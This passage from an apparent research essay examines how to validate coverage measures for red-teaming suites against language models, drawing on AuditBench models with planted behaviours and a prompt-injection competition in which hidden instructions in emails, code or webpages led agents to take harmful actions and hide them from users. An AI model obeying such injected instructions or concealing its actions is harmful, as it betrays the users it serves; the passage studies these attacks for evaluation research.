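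This matters most for coverage of internal states. A shift that appears on every input wouldn't by itself make one suite score higher than another, but a measure that takes its targets from the difference between a model and its original version could lead testers directly to the planted topic. The measure would then seem to predict failures much better than it would in practice. Mixing ordinary text into the training material mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues caution that other artefacts may remain.

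Software researchers had the same doubt about mutants, so Just and colleagues checked whether suites that detect more mutants also detect more real bugs. Red-teaming needs an equivalent check. The *AuditBench* models would be a convenient place to start because they have both planted behaviours and whatever faults Llama 3.3 had before the extra training. Researchers could test whether suites that find more of the planted behaviours also find more of the original faults.

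### Failures that other people find later

A second source of known failures is an independent red team or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the problems they report. The evaluator freezes one version of the target model, records each suite's coverage and runs every suite. Outsiders then attack the same version, and the evaluator counts how many of their distinct failures each suite had already found. These failures occur naturally in the model, and the people who found them did not help design the coverage measure.

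Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that produced data of this kind. Participants hid instructions in emails, code or webpages that an AI agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Across the 13 models, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

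As a list of known failures, the results have several weaknesses:

- The list is incomplete in an uneven way. Participants chose their own scenarios, and a small number of skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. A suite that finds a real failure nobody else tried to find would get no credit for it.
- The organisers removed only exact duplicates. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which used a fake simulation with a control panel and worked in 21 scenarios on nine models. These could count as 63 failures, 21 or one.
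- Many attacks failed when the organisers ran them again on the model they had originally broken. The share that worked again was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. A suite could therefore contain the very same attack and miss the failure by chance.
- Three quarters of the attempts never went to a judge, so nobody knows how many of those would have counted as successes.

Researchers also risk using the same failures twice, first to build a coverage measure and then to test it. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, which would be natural targets for a coverage measure. But because the strategies came from this competition, its results can't provide an independent test of that measure. Researchers could instead take the targets from one competition and the failures from another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition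 on the same platform, held in March and April 2025 with 22 models.

Researchers could also use the competition data to study people as generators. Participants made 585 attempts each on average. For everyone with at least 200 attempts on the same model, researchers could count the strategies each person tried in the first 200 and compare that with the number of distinct successes. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because testers adapt to earlier results and more skilled people may both try more strategies and succeed more often. The UK and US government AI institutes have the full dataset and could do this analysis without recruiting anyone.

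### Incidents after release

Failures that harm real users matter most, but they are the hardest to use as evidence. Few become public, and a popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one even if the popular model is safer. Victims may also not notice a failure. For example, Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent's final reply may look normal after a successful attack.

Before release, developers also fix many of the failures they find, so if a suite with wide coverage works well, the model should have fewer later incidents in the areas the suite covered. Scoring suites by how many later incidents fall in those areas would therefore make good suites look bad. It would be better to compare later incidents in covered and uncovered areas of the same model, as Ahmed and colleagues did with later bug fixes in Java code. The comparison should account for how often people use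 the model in each area. Even then, it wouldn't show whether testing caused the difference.

Incidents are therefore best used as an occasional check on the other two sources. If a serious incident involves a type of attack that isn't in any cell of the grid, the list of targets needs revision regardless of the correlations.

### When generators aim for coverage

A coverage measure may stop predicting failures once someone tries to raise it. A generator rewarded for filling a grid can put one weak prompt in each cell, and one rewarded for RACC scores might learn to write harmless questions that mention many harmful topics. The measure should therefore pass a second test after generators have had a chance to optimise for it.

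Each generator would get the same budget under three conditions: working as usual, rewarded for coverage, and rewarded for simple diversity. The researchers would then check whether the first condition's relationship between coverage and the number of failures found still holds in the second.

In result 1 of the invented example, generator B has an average coverage of 60% and finds 12 failures. Suppose rewarding B for coverage raises its average to 95% at the same cost. The earlier relationship predicts that B will then find about 19 failures. If it finds 19, coverage works as a goal as well as a predictor. If it finds 13, coverage was a good predictor only while nobody was trying to increase it. If it finds fewer than 12, rewarding coverage made B worse at finding failures.

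The last outcome is realistic. When DeepXplore tried to increase neuron coverage in image classifiers, it found 10% to 14% fewer failing inputs. In their language-model study, Ren and colleagues found more errors with coverage guidance than with a random baseline, but the baseline was not a fair match. They also didn't test whether coverage still predicted errors among the suites produced by the guided search.

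Sorokin and colleagues come closest to the diversity condition because some of their searches rewarded distance from earlier failures. But they compared the variety of failures only in equal-sized samples, and this test needs the total number of distinct failures found per budget.

### A new version of the model

Evaluators usually want to apply a measure to a model that didn't exist when researchers validated it. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition and reran them on the 13 original models and two others. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

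Part of this drop is a selection effect, since the collection included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. But those attacks can't explain the whole drop. The collection has at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against that model 36% of the time.

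A formula fitted on the old version would therefore predict far too many failures in the new one. It could still rank suites correctly if every suite's failures fell by the same proportion, but the competition results suggest they might not. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models at rates of 44% to 81%. Two suites could fill the same cells of a grid, one with simple attacks and the other with sophisticated ones. Both might find many failures in a weak model, but only the sophisticated suite would find many in a strong one.

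The researchers should fit the relationship between coverage and failures found on one version of the model and apply it unchanged to the next, reporting errors in the predicted number of failures separately from errors in ranking. They can use the same grid for every version, but a measure of hidden states has to be rebuilt each time because the directions or neurons it counts belong to a particular model. The procedure for finding them carries over, so each new version tests that procedure again.

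### What existing studies leave out

The table compares the six language-model studies closest to this design. The study by Zhao and colleagues is about tests of Java code, and the other five are about a model's own errors or harmful answers.

| Study | What it holds equal | Baseline | What counts as a failure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Number of prompts, in some comparisons | Random choice of the next prompt | Each successful jailbreak | Correlation across suites; distinct failures |
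| Ren and colleagues | Number of texts | Harmless typos; random changes | Each wrong answer | Suites with varying numbers of errors; equal running time |
| Wei and colleagues | Number of prompts | Other harmful prompts; neuron-level measures | Each successful attack | Suites with outcomes unknown in advance; a simple diversity baseline |
| Munshi and colleagues | 15,000 queries | Random prompts | Each failing cell of the grid | Failures defined without the grid; comparison within a method |
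| Sorokin and colleagues | Two hours per run | Random and combinatorial selection | Each failing prompt, and clusters of them | Whether coverage predicts failures between runs of one method |
| Zhao and colleagues | Number of tests, in some comparisons | None chosen without regard to coverage | Each real bug | Repeated suites for the same method; direct measures of cost |

None of the six studies tests whether a relationship found in one model predicts failures in its next version. Four of them, by Zhou, Ren, Munshi and Sorokin and their respective colleagues, use coverage or diversity to guide a search, but none of these checks whether the measure still predicts failures among the resulting suites. *AuditBench* and the prompt-injection competition provide many known failures and thousands of attempts to find them, but neither relates a red-teamer's coverage to the number of distinct failures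 found.
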